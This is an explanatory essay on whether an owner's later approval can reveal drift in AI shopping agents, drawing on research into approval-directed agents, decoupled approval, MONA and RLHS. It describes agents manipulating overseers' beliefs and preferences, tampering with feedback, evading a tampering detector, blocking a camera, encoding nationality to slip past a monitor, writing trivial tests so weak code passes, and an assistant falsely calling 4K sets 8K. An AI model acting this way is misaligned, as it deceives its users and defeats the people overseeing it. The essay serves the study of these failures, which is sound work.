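# Hindsight approval as a test of AI agents' purchases, and the agents' power to shape that approval

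## Judging an agent's purchases by the owner's later approval

An AI shopping agent is a program that searches for products, compares them and pays for them with its owner's money. Owners' instructions tend to be short, vague and liable to change. Drift is a gap, usually a growing one, between what the agent buys and what its owner wants. One way to look for drift is to ask the owner whether she endorses a purchase after she has lived with it for a while. That endorsement is hindsight approval. But the agent may be in touch with the owner the whole time, and what it tells her can change her answer.

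Suppose an owner, Dana, tells her agent, "Keep me in decent running shoes and don't overspend." In March it buys her a pair for $180. A $110 pair would have been enough, since she runs three times a week on pavement and isn't training for anything. Has the agent drifted?

Purchases like this can already go through without the owner's sign-off, though few do. Amazon's assistant automatically buys a product once it reaches a price the user has set, according to Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026). Walmart announced in October that customers could let an agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, still has the user confirm every purchase, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*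 (2026). Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* cites a Bain & Company estimate that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide.

### Why the instruction does not settle it

"Decent" and "overspend" have no numbers attached. Dana may have had in mind her last pair, which cost $95, her sister's, which cost $250, or nothing at all. If someone had asked her in March how much extra cushioning was worth to her, she might well have had no answer.

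An experiment with 2025 models shows that agents can follow the same loose request and still buy different products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store with eight products in each category. They told each model that the shopper had given no particular requirements and that it should pick what would suit a typical person. Among the fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. A product's place on the page also affected the choice, and after an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom one. Newer models will have other tendencies.

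When an owner states her requirements, an outsider can check the agent's work against them without consulting her. Visa tested 22 models this way, and they failed in about 43% of runs. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* reports that more than half of those failures involved products that did not match what the customer had asked for. An outsider could not check Dana's shoes this way. Such a check also would not have helped the startup founder in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, who told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. The agent had done what he asked, so an outsider would need his account to see what went wrong.

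So it makes sense to ask the owner, and to wait before asking. Dana doesn't need complete written instructions, because she can recognise a bad purchase that she never thought to forbid. By June she also knows things that nobody knew in March, such as how the shoes feel after 300 miles, whether her knee still aches, and what else she needed the money for. If she has taken up trail running since then, she can judge by what she wants now. John Stuart Mill thought a person's judgement of her own interest deserved deference when it rested on actual experience, and much less when she formed it beforehand and could not reverse it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin quotes the passage in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*.

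### Which approval, and how it comes about

On the day the shoes arrive, the agent asks for a rating, and Dana taps five stars. This is immediate approval, which she gives at the end of the interaction, before she has run in the shoes. In June she says she is glad the agent bought them, which is hindsight approval. Hypothetical approval is what she would say if she were fully informed and knew, for example, that the $110 pair was on sale the same morning. It can differ from her verdict in June because wearing one pair for three months teaches her nothing about the pair she never tried.

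Hypothetical approval may be the best account of what it means for a purchase to serve Dana, but it is hard to use as a test because nobody can collect it. Somebody has to estimate what an informed Dana would say, and the estimator's own tastes can easily influence the answer. Dworkin gives the example of a motorist who knows the risks and still thinks that fastening a seat belt is too much bother. The argument goes that if he were badly hurt in a crash, he would look back and admit that the bother wasn't so bad. He probably would, but that is a prediction about how he will value things as well as about what will happen to him. Dworkin concedes that a dispute over what rational people would accept can really be a dispute about values. An agent that estimated its own owner's informed opinion would face the same problem, and its estimate would also be used to judge its own purchases.

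Dana's actual approval in June could come about in three ways. The shoes may be good for her: they fit, her knee has stopped aching and she can spare the money. Her beliefs about the purchase may also have changed. The agent's delivery note could falsely describe $180 as a third off, claim that cheaper shoes wear out by summer and omit the $110 pair, leading Dana to approve because she thinks she got a bargain. Or her preferences may have changed. If the agent spends the spring sending her marathon plans and reviews of racing shoes, by June she may care about her pace in a way she didn't in March. The $180 pair would then be the right choice by her new standards, and everything she believes about the shoes might be true.

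Manufactured approval is approval that the agent obtained by changing the owner's beliefs or preferences instead of by buying well. Many changes in an owner's views don't make her approval manufactured. If the agent truthfully tells Dana that the wider toe box ended her blisters, she is approving a good purchase that she now understands better. If a friend talks her into racing, her preferences have changed, but the agent didn't change them. Counting such changes was one reason to ask her late, but a test that counts them also gives the agent a chance to influence her answer by changing her mind.

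### The objection, premise by premise

The objection to hindsight approval can be set out like this:

1. Whether Dana approves in June depends on what she then believes about the purchase and what she then wants.
2. Before June, the agent can change what she believes and what she wants.
3. An agent that people judge by her approval will tend to use that power, at least where talking her round is easier than buying well.
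4. Approval that the agent produced in this way is no evidence that the purchase served her.
5. So when people judge an agent by its owner's later approval, that approval is weak evidence that its spending has not drifted.

Premise 1 is hard to deny when applied to the verdict Dana actually gives, so a reply to it has to appeal to the verdict she would give if she knew the facts. A misleading delivery note cannot affect this hypothetical approval. But hypothetical approval gives less protection if the agent changes what she wants, unless we also ask what she would have wanted if the agent had left her alone.

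Other replies challenge premise 2 by proposing ways to reduce the agent's power. Someone else could collect Dana's verdict and show her the pairs the agent passed over. Waiting before asking her would also help, since no message can remove a blister or change a bank statement. How much power the agent would still have is an empirical question, and the early signs aren't reassuring. The law professor Mark Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, cites research in which AI shopping agents shape preferences, increase spending and make consumers less likely to return what they bought. The effect on returns matters most here because sending the shoes back is one of the clearest ways Dana can withdraw her approval.

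Premise 3 is about what an agent will do with its influence, and it can be false even when premise 2 is true. If nobody trains, selects or pays the agent based on Dana's answer, nothing in particular pushes it to influence that answer. A reply to premise 4 has to be philosophical: one person can lead another to want something without making her worse off, as music teachers often do with their pupils.

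Even when the agent doesn't influence its owner, the test errs in both directions. It misses drift whenever the owner has nothing to compare the purchase with. Dana likes her $180 shoes, has never heard of the $110 pair, and approves the purchase. When the next pair costs $200, she compares it with the $180 pair and approves again, so the drift grows without her ever objecting.

The test also flags good purchases. Suppose the agent had bought Dana a firmer shoe that feels wrong for a month and then cures her knee. If asked in the third week, she would disapprove. Mill wrote, in another passage that Dworkin quotes, that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation", and a milder version of that holds for anyone who has not yet got used to something. Dana would also disapprove of a sensible choice if the soles came off because of a faulty batch of glue that nobody could have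 known about. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, the philosopher Eric Chwang (2009) distinguishes judging an act by how things turned out from judging it by what the person could reasonably have expected. The second is what matters for detecting drift. Over fifty purchases, though, luck mostly averages out, while persuasion doesn't because it pushes every verdict the same way.

### The same worry in the ethics of paternalism

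Philosophers debated the role of later approval before shopping agents existed, in discussions of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's liberty for that person's own good. The standard case was a parent restricting a child who objects. Dworkin described the parent as making a wager that the child will later recognise the wisdom of the restriction. The wager is on "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will come to welcome.

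Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based a general theory on consent. Consent could justify an interference if the person gave it explicitly beforehand, gave it afterwards, or was afterwards disposed to give it, on request or on learning some relevant fact. (Van De Veer (1979) sets out these conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, a reply to her.) That disposition is close to hypothetical approval. The interference may itself produce the consent that is supposed to justify it, and Carter's master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), had already allowed for this. It holds that consent does not suffice if someone gained it by "warping" the subject's preferences, or if it rests on missing information or a logical error. Dana's case fits these exceptions fairly well, since she lacks the information about the $110 pair and a spring of marathon plans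 could count as warping.

Chwang, who defends subsequent consent, considers an extreme case in which a mad scientist brainwashes bystanders into consenting afterwards to whatever he did to them. He replies that people could also be brainwashed into consenting beforehand, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless, so the problem is the brainwashing rather than the timing. If the victim had an opinion before the brainwashing, that opinion should count for more. Cases where the person had no earlier opinion are harder. Parents, in ordinary homes as well as in cults, restrict their children and also teach them the values by which they will later judge the restrictions. Chwang thinks one must then look at the causal chain that led to the consent. A chain that bypasses the person's rational faculties is bad, but he leaves open how to sort the rest.

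Shoppers are in the children's position more often than one might think. Dana had no opinion about midsole foam until the agent supplied one, so she has no earlier verdict to fall back on. A one-sided delivery note doesn't have the fault Chwang names, because it doesn't bypass her reasoning. It works because she can reason well from what it tells her. Carter's exception for missing information does apply.

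Other critics think later opinion is irrelevant. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, imagines a father who withholds ice cream from four-year-old Billy until he eats his vegetables. The father needs guidance at dinner, so a verdict years later is no use to him. Billy may welcome the rule, then resent it, then welcome it again. He may also die before he forms a view, and surely that wouldn't make the father wrong. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* similarly concludes that if someone is stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge and later condemns the interference, it was still justified, but repeating it would be wrong. The same seems true of the shoes. Dana's "no" in June may be a poor test of the March purchase, but the agent can still treat it as a good instruction for September.

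Being glad of something is different from having agreed to it. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, describes a surgeon who repairs a broken nose and adds cosmetic work that the patient has expressly refused. The patient loves the new nose, but the surgeon has still wronged him. Sun confines the argument to consent about one's own body and allows that property may follow other rules. Chwang agrees that gladness isn't consent, and gives the example of a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. The owner can be delighted and still want compensation for the bag. For Chwang, consenting only means not minding, in the sense of giving up the claim to compensation.

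Most of this dispute is about whether an act that lacked consent at the time can become permissible later. (The law addresses this through ratification, in which a person adopts a deal that someone else made in her name.) A test of drift uses hindsight approval only as evidence, so it doesn't have to explain how consent could work backward in time. Dana's verdict in June can be evidence about the shoes bought in March, just as a blister in June can. The worry about what caused the verdict still applies, and so does a practical lesson about wording. Dana might say that she is glad to have the shoes, that the agent should not have spent $180, and that she can't be bothered to send them back. A survey's result would depend on which of these answers it counted as approval.

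### Measuring approval and optimising for it

Much depends on what happens to Dana's answer after she gives it. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 purchases are good, meaning they serve the owner, and that owners later approve of 90% of the good purchases and 30% of the bad ones. Owners then approve of 63 good purchases and 9 bad ones. Someone who only observes these answers, without feeding anything back to the agent, learns a fair amount, because an approved purchase has about an 88% chance of being good, compared with 70% for purchases overall.

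Now suppose the company behind the agent uses the same answers to choose between versions of it. Approval rises when a version buys better shoes, but also when it writes more persuasive delivery notes. Say the company ends up with a version that buys no better than before, but whose notes raise approval of bad purchases from 30% to 85%. Out of every 100 purchases, owners now approve 63 good ones and 25.5 bad ones. An approved purchase therefore has a 71% chance of being good, hardly better than the 70% chance for purchases overall. Yet total approval has risen from 72% to 88.5%, which looks like progress to the company.

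This can happen without an agent that intends to deceive anybody, because the company only had to pick the version with the best numbers. Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Paying the company by approval, for instance through a commission only on shoes that the customer keeps, gives it an incentive with a similar effect. Optimising for approval can still be useful. An agent that keeps buying the wrong size will gain the most approval by buying the right one, so early optimisation may mainly improve its purchases. The trouble starts when changing the delivery note becomes an easier way to raise approval than choosing a better shoe.

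Training applies the pressure most directly, and one widely used way of training chatbots works on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people look at pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual version they fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

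P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's score pulls ahead. Finally they adjust the original model, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. The procedure reinforces whatever raters reliably like, whether an answer is correct or only sounds it. Approval-directed agents, which take whatever action they predict their overseer would rate highest, bring the rating into each choice instead.

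Raters in RLHF normally judge an answer when they read it, so RLHF optimises for immediate approval, such as the five stars Dana gives on the day the shoes arrive. Developers could instead collect the rating later, so that it reflects how the purchase turned out. If Dana rated the shoes in June, three months after delivery, the agent would get a lower rating because they fell apart in May. But the agent would also have had those three months to influence Dana's rating.

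## Approval-directed agents: choosing what an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, later a pioneer of RLHF, proposed approval-directed agents in a December 2014 essay, which Arbital hosts as *Approval directed agents*. He offered them as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which work out what would bring about some outcome and then do it.

### How Arthur chooses

The essay describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action it could take if he considered that action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

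To show what the code might look like, Christiano imagines a system that can put a probability on any sentence in plain English. For each possible action, the program uses this system to estimate how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It then picks the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose Dana's shopping agent works this way. In March it might choose among buying the $110 pair, buying the $180 pair and asking her how much cushioning is worth to her. It can compare the two purchases without bothering her, because it predicts what she would say about each. But if it predicts that she would rather be asked than have it buy either pair, it asks her.

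In the basic version of the proposal, Arthur predicts Hugh's opinion of an action, and Hugh need never give that opinion or find out how the action went. Christiano mentions hindsight as one of several aids that an imagined Hugh could use when rating, along with powerful computers, many assistants and a great deal of time. Arthur therefore acts on hypothetical approval, which may differ from what Hugh will be glad of later, and Dana's actual verdict in June plays no part.

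Hindsight can even make Arthur's choices worse if Hugh rates carelessly. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. This mistake is easy to make with hindsight because the rater always knows whether the bridge held.

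Christiano suggests that Hugh give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Hugh could also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a collapse scored, say, −100 and waiting scored 0.9, the expected rating of crossing would fall to about −0.01 and Arthur would wait. Hugh should probably do both. Dana could likewise forgive the agent for a bad batch of glue, and give it no credit for a reckless order from an unknown seller that happened to turn out well.

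### What the design gains and what it gives up

Christiano's main argument for the design is that it fails gracefully. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since its owner would otherwise correct it. An approval-directed agent with a slightly wrong overseer mostly does poor work. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur works carelessly and somebody soon notices. Likewise, if Dana doesn't bother to think about shoes, her agent buys them carelessly but has no particular reason to hide this from her. Christiano allows one exception, when Hugh would approve of concealing the mistake.

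Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected to this optimism. In a comment on a related essay on Arbital, Christiano says the objection concerns how a predictor of human judgements would generalise. The objection has some merit, because an agent that picks the option with the highest predicted rating from a great many will tend to pick one that its predictor has overestimated.

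The design also leaves its builders with few decisions to settle in advance. A goal-directed agent may never correct a wrong goal by itself, and the goal may be hard to fix later. Arthur responds to an unforeseen situation in whatever way Hugh would most approve of, and it can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of that. When Dana takes up trail running, nobody has to rewrite her instructions, because the agent can predict the ratings she would give as a trail runner.

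Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. A chess program built this way would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and those may lose. Dana's agent might know that a firmer shoe would hurt for a month and then cure her knee, but it still wouldn't choose the shoe if she couldn't be convinced of this.

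Christiano suggests several ways to raise the limit that Hugh's judgment places on Arthur. The imagined Hugh can think for much longer than a real one could, and he can judge small steps in Arthur's reasoning instead of its final choice. Arthur can also help set up a more capable overseer for its successor. But thinking for very long might change what Hugh cares about, so Christiano prefers a more conservative standard, such as what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

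An imagined rating can also be manipulated. Suppose a program could simulate Hugh perfectly, show him a description of every possible plan and pick the plan he liked best. With enough plans to search, it would find one that the simulated Hugh approved because its description was manipulative. Defenders of the design reply that the harm then comes from reading the description rather than from carrying out the plan, and that the risk shrinks if Hugh judges single actions instead of long sequences. This is a reason to describe purchases briefly and plainly, by listing the brand, the price and what else was on sale.

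Christiano's answer was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then not look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of the search.

### Ratings entered after the fact

One version of the proposal, which Christiano calls "learning from examples", does use later ratings. He was less comfortable with this version. At each time step, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval and records what it observes. Hugh may then enter a rating for any action at any time step, including actions that Arthur never took. Arthur gradually learns from these examples that "approval" means whatever rating Hugh will later enter.

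Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", even though the setup seems to encourage Arthur to manipulate Hugh. He contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward and would seize control of the reward signal. He adds an important caveat in brackets, that Arthur's choice depends on its self-predictions, because what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now.

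Dana's agent can buy the $110 pair, buy the $180 pair, or buy the $180 pair and write her a flattering report. In the report, the agent praises her progress as a runner and tells her that she has outgrown cheap shoes. These invented ratings out of ten show what Dana would enter for each option in two circumstances.

| Option | If she has not read the report | If she has read it |
|---|---|---|
| $110 pair | 6 | 3 |
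| $180 pair | 4 | 6 |
| $180 pair plus report | 3 | 8 |

The basic agent uses the ratings Dana would give without having read the report. The cheap pair rates highest, with a 6, and the report rates lowest because she dislikes being flattered.

Now suppose the agent predicts, for each option, the rating Dana would enter after the agent had taken that option. She reads the report only if the agent sends it, so the agent compares 6 for the cheap pair, 4 for the expensive pair and 8 for the expensive pair with the report. It buys the expensive pair and sends the report. The shoes and Dana's opinion in March are the same as before, and the only change is that the agent now counts the report's effect on her as a reason to send it.

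Christiano's retroactive Arthur doesn't yet know whether the report will go out, so it assigns that a probability, p, and uses the same p for all three options. The expected ratings are then 6 − 3p for the cheap pair, 4 + 2p for the expensive pair and 3 + 5p for the expensive pair plus report. If p is 10%, the ratings are 5.7, 4.2 and 3.5, and the agent buys the cheap pair. If p is 90%, they are 3.3, 5.8 and 7.5, and it buys the expensive pair and sends the report. The agent switches between these two options at p = 37.5%.

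So Christiano's claim is right in a limited sense. Arthur never gives sending the report extra credit for changing Dana's mind, because it scores every option with the same mixture of predicted ratings from a Dana who has read the report and a Dana who hasn't. But if Arthur expects to send the report, it will predict the ratings of a Dana who has read it, who would favour sending it. Expecting not to send it can likewise lead Arthur not to.

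Christiano conceded about as much when a critic asked whether Arthur would show Hugh an argument that hacked his mind into giving high approval. He answered that Arthur hacks Hugh only if it already assigns hacking a high enough probability, whereas AIXI compares the unhacked Hugh's rating of doing nothing with the hacked Hugh's rating of hacking. He said it was hard to know whether Arthur would hack Hugh. For protection he relied more on keeping each action too small to contain a whole attack, and on defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. In Dana's case, this definition means using only the ratings she would give without having read the report.

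The retroactive version also lets other people influence the agent. If a seller could gain access to Dana's rating form, the seller's ratings could influence the agent before they were entered, as long as the agent expected them. Christiano thought this version was promising but said he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

### Whether the risk goes away without hindsight

If later ratings cause the trouble, the natural remedy is for the overseer to judge every action beforehand. Wei Dai, who has debated these designs with Christiano for years, understood approval-directed agents to work this way, with the overseer rating an action highly only if she can herself foresee good consequences.

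Christiano had been describing a different danger. Someone who wants an AI to protect him from attack rewards it whenever it looks as though nobody attacked him. The AI then learns to disable whatever would have alerted him to an attack. Dai thought an overseer who judged by foresight would avoid this problem.

Christiano replied that foresight often rests on experience. An overseer may expect an action to turn out well simply because similar actions have turned out well before. The same risks can then appear even if the design doesn't use hindsight. But if she refuses to reason this way, she gives up a lot of useful knowledge and her agent falls behind its competitors.

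Dai wasn't satisfied, because people who act for themselves face the same problem. Someone defending his own network might try a measure that happens to disable his attack detector. He would then see no attacks and keep using that measure. This seems a fair point, though a person who stumbles on such a measure is in less danger than one whose agent has searched thousands of measures for the one that looks best.

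The shopping case is similar. Suppose Dana approves of chatty delivery notes in advance because all her past purchases with chatty notes have seemed good. She is judging by foresight, but if the notes made those purchases seem good, the agent's past influence on her has already shaped her forecast.

The 2026 post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* returns to the idea but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the method Christiano hoped to use to build such agents. IDA repeatedly uses AI help to strengthen an overseer and then trains a faster system to imitate the result. The post takes up the researcher Abram Demski's argument that an agent that maximises the output of a person's evaluation will manipulate the person. If the agent instead has the person as she is now evaluate its plans, she would give "brainwash the human" a low score, because nobody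 has brainwashed her yet.

This approach works well for Dana's spring of marathon plans. The Dana of March would judge the plan to turn her into a racer, and she would presumably reject it. The approach has two difficulties, both of which the post credits to Demski. First, nobody can inspect the billions or trillions of plans that an advanced agent would consider, so a learned imitation of the person has to do it, and its judgments may differ from hers. Second, the imitation has only the person's knowledge, so it cannot judge a plan that uses ideas unfamiliar to her.

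The post uses pride as a human parallel. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but does not want to win it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest, because while considering the plan he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The post presents this as evidence that an agent can want approval without wanting to get it by deception, but acknowledges that it offers no plan for building this motivation into an AI.

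In the comments, one reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Another pointed out that a real Hugh who discovers a trick turns against whoever tricked him. Both comments show why it is useful to get Dana's verdict in June, when she knows whether the shoes gave her blisters. A judgment fixed in March would miss this, although the agent couldn't persuade her to change it.

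### Decoupled approval: asking about another action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to keep the feedback while removing the agent's reason to corrupt it. Their first example, which is close to Dana's case, is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. The assistant may learn to make her preferences easier to satisfy, for example by turning her into someone who gives high ratings.

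Their remedy is to ask about an action other than the one the agent took. The agent has a policy, which gives each available action a probability. In every round of training the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an action from the policy, and the agent carries it out.
2. It draws a second action, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. The overseer rates the query, and the agent receives the rating, which the action it carried out may have corrupted.
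4. The algorithm uses that rating to make the query more or less likely in future.

In symbols, the last step changes the policy's parameters θ to

θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s),

where k is the query, s the situation, π(k | s) the probability that the policy gives the query, d the rating received and α the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) points in the direction that makes k more likely. An ordinary approval-based method is the same except that k is always the action the agent has just taken.

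The guarantee assumes that the agent's action can corrupt the rating only by adding an amount, of any size, that is the same whichever query the overseer is rating. Since the algorithm draws the action and the query independently, the corruption's average effect on the update is the average amount added multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is zero because the queries' probabilities always sum to one, so the expected update is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

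In the shoe example, suppose the flattering report puts Dana in a good mood and adds 4 points to any rating she gives. Her honest ratings are still 6 for the cheap pair, 4 for the expensive pair and 3 for the expensive pair plus the report. An agent that learns only from ratings of what it has done receives 6, 4 and 7, so it learns to send the report. Under decoupled approval, an agent that starts by taking the three options equally often sends the report a third of the time, whichever option Dana is rating. This raises all three average ratings by the same amount, to 7.3, 5.3 and 4.3, so the cheap pair still leads.

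Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point. A large one, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The feedback reaches the agent through pairs of blocks, with the distance between them encoding a number, so an agent can change the feedback it receives by pushing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points.

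An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning on the reward shown by the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of only 1.0 point from apples. An agent that learned from approval one step at a time, but without decoupling, tampered in 18% and earned 13.4. With decoupling, the figures were 6% and 13.7. An agent trained on rewards it could not corrupt also tampered in 6% of episodes, so the remaining cases are probably accidental collisions with the blocks. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching to step-by-step approval, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

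The researchers also tried punishing tampering directly. They trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an ordinary agent it had not seen before, then used its verdict as a penalty when training a new agent. The new agent learned to nudge each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and it tampered in 84% of episodes. Similarly, a company that trained its shopping agent to avoid notes that a filter flags as manipulative could end up with manipulative notes that the filter misses.

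The approval in these experiments came from a neural network already well trained on the task, so the experiments do not show whether people could supply ratings this good. Dana would have trouble, because if the agent bought the $180 pair, decoupling might require her to rate the $110 pair, which she has never worn. Asking her in June made sense largely because she would know how the shoes felt.

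The assumption about corruption is a bigger problem for a shopping agent. A good mood might raise all of Dana's ratings alike, but sales talk favours particular products. In the table above, the report raises the rating of its own option from 3 to 8 and lowers that of the cheap pair from 6 to 3. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their guarantee does not cover such actions. They suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely takes them.

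The shoe ratings fit that suspicion. If the agent starts by sending the report a third of the time, the average ratings are 5 for the cheap pair and about 4.7 for each of the others, and training moves it towards the cheap pair. If it starts by sending the report half the time, the averages are 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and training moves it towards the report. The result is self-fulfilling, as it was for Christiano's retroactive Arthur, but here it depends on the agent's actual habits instead of its predictions about itself. Decoupled approval could therefore help an honest shopping agent stay that way, but it might make an agent that is already pushy worse.

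### MONA: rating a step before its results are known

Decoupling protects a rating from the action taken at the same moment, but Dana's agent also has months to influence how she answers a later question. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses that kind of long-term influence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its current action plus all the rewards it can expect afterwards. This is how an agent learns to do something in March that pays off in June. MONA cuts the later rewards out of the sum. For each action a in situation s, it trains the agent to maximise only

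r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The optimisation is short-sighted, and any foresight comes from the overseer, who must give her estimate without seeing what the action led to.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval of its current step, for instance by convincing a human rater that the action will turn out well.

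In one experiment, the agent wrote the tests used to judge its own program. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain English. It first wrote test cases, which another model scored from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, with a small deduction if there were fewer than ten. It then wrote the program and earned a score from 0 to 1 based on how many of its own tests the program passed. Nobody scored the tests on how much of the problem they covered.

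The researchers trained ten agents with each method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents learned to write correct but trivial tests, then shoddy programs that passed them. They earned high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA agents were scored in exactly the same way, but earned less measured reward and did better on the separate tests. They also tried trivial tests during training, but MONA gave them no credit in the first step for making the second step easier.

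A shopping agent that writes its own delivery notes is in a similar position, because its note in March helps set the standard for the verdict in June. Every statement in the note can be true, like the trivial tests, even if the note leaves out the $110 pair.

Another experiment used a small grid on which an agent can push two blocks into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 points for any move that doesn't put one in. The game ends when a camera detects a block entering the hole, so the intended result is one block and about 1 point. But the agent can first block the camera's view with one of the blocks and then push both into the hole. This earns a second point, so it raises the total score unless it takes more than about 100 extra moves.

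Agents that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent, which optimised one move at a time using accurate approval, put in a single block as intended. The researchers then added random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning distance gave good performance without any cheating. This suggests that the method can work with a quite fallible overseer, at least on a small grid.

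The result most directly relevant to hindsight approval comes from a third setting, in which a model reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

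Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor hardly ever objected. The MONA agent did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the rater's approval of the rewritten text with the score obtained when a fixed copy of the model used that text to decide on the loan. The agent still optimised only one step, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy picked up on the tone and made more profitable decisions. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

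That is close to the opposite of asking Dana in June. If a company uses her June verdict as the approval for each step in March, the agent is again rewarded for whatever made her inclined to approve. Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself. In the least safe, she waits for the real result and computes the approval from it, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and removes its benefit.

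Forecasts of an overseer's rating can also mislead. The researchers consider an overseer who opens a prediction market on how an action will score. In the loan case, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score and push up the approval for cheating. A company could make the same mistake with Dana by asking an excellent forecaster, "How will she rate this in June?" The forecast for the flattering report would be an 8. The company would do better to ask whether the shoes will suit her and whether she can spare the money.

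MONA's designers acknowledge that it will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and that it gives up good strategies no overseer could have recognised in advance. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025, the designers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could usually spot and fix.

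The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agents could still have written code that recognised the expected tests and returned stored answers. Telling users what they want to hear is also a single-step problem, so MONA alone would not stop Dana's agent from sending one well-chosen compliment. The designers advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and using other methods to catch problems within a step.

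For a buying agent, this would mean that Dana, or someone acting for her, rates each purchase and each message when the agent proposes it. In March, the overseer would rate a marathon reading list only as a reading list, and the rating would not rise if the list made Dana fonder of racing shoes by June. The overseer would also have to judge the $180 pair on what people knew in March. If the soles came off in May, the overseer might be warier of the brand next time, but the rating that trained the agent would stay the same.

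Dana can still give her verdict in June under such a scheme. The company can use her verdict to check whether the overseer's forecasts were accurate, as long as it keeps the verdict out of training and out of the choice between versions.

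## A shopping assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is the strongest experimental case for hindsight approval. MONA's designers wanted to keep results out of the ratings that train an agent, whereas Liang, Hu and colleagues trained shopping assistants on ratings that buyers gave after finding out what they had bought. Those assistants misled buyers far less than assistants trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation.

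### Why early ratings reward raised hopes

In one example, a buyer needed a television with 8K resolution. The shop had three sets, at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. All of them were 4K, but only the assistant knew this. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the buyer that the two cheaper sets were 8K, and the buyer chose the $1,021 one, pleased to save $465. An assistant trained with hindsight said that no set met the requirement, and the buyer left without buying one.

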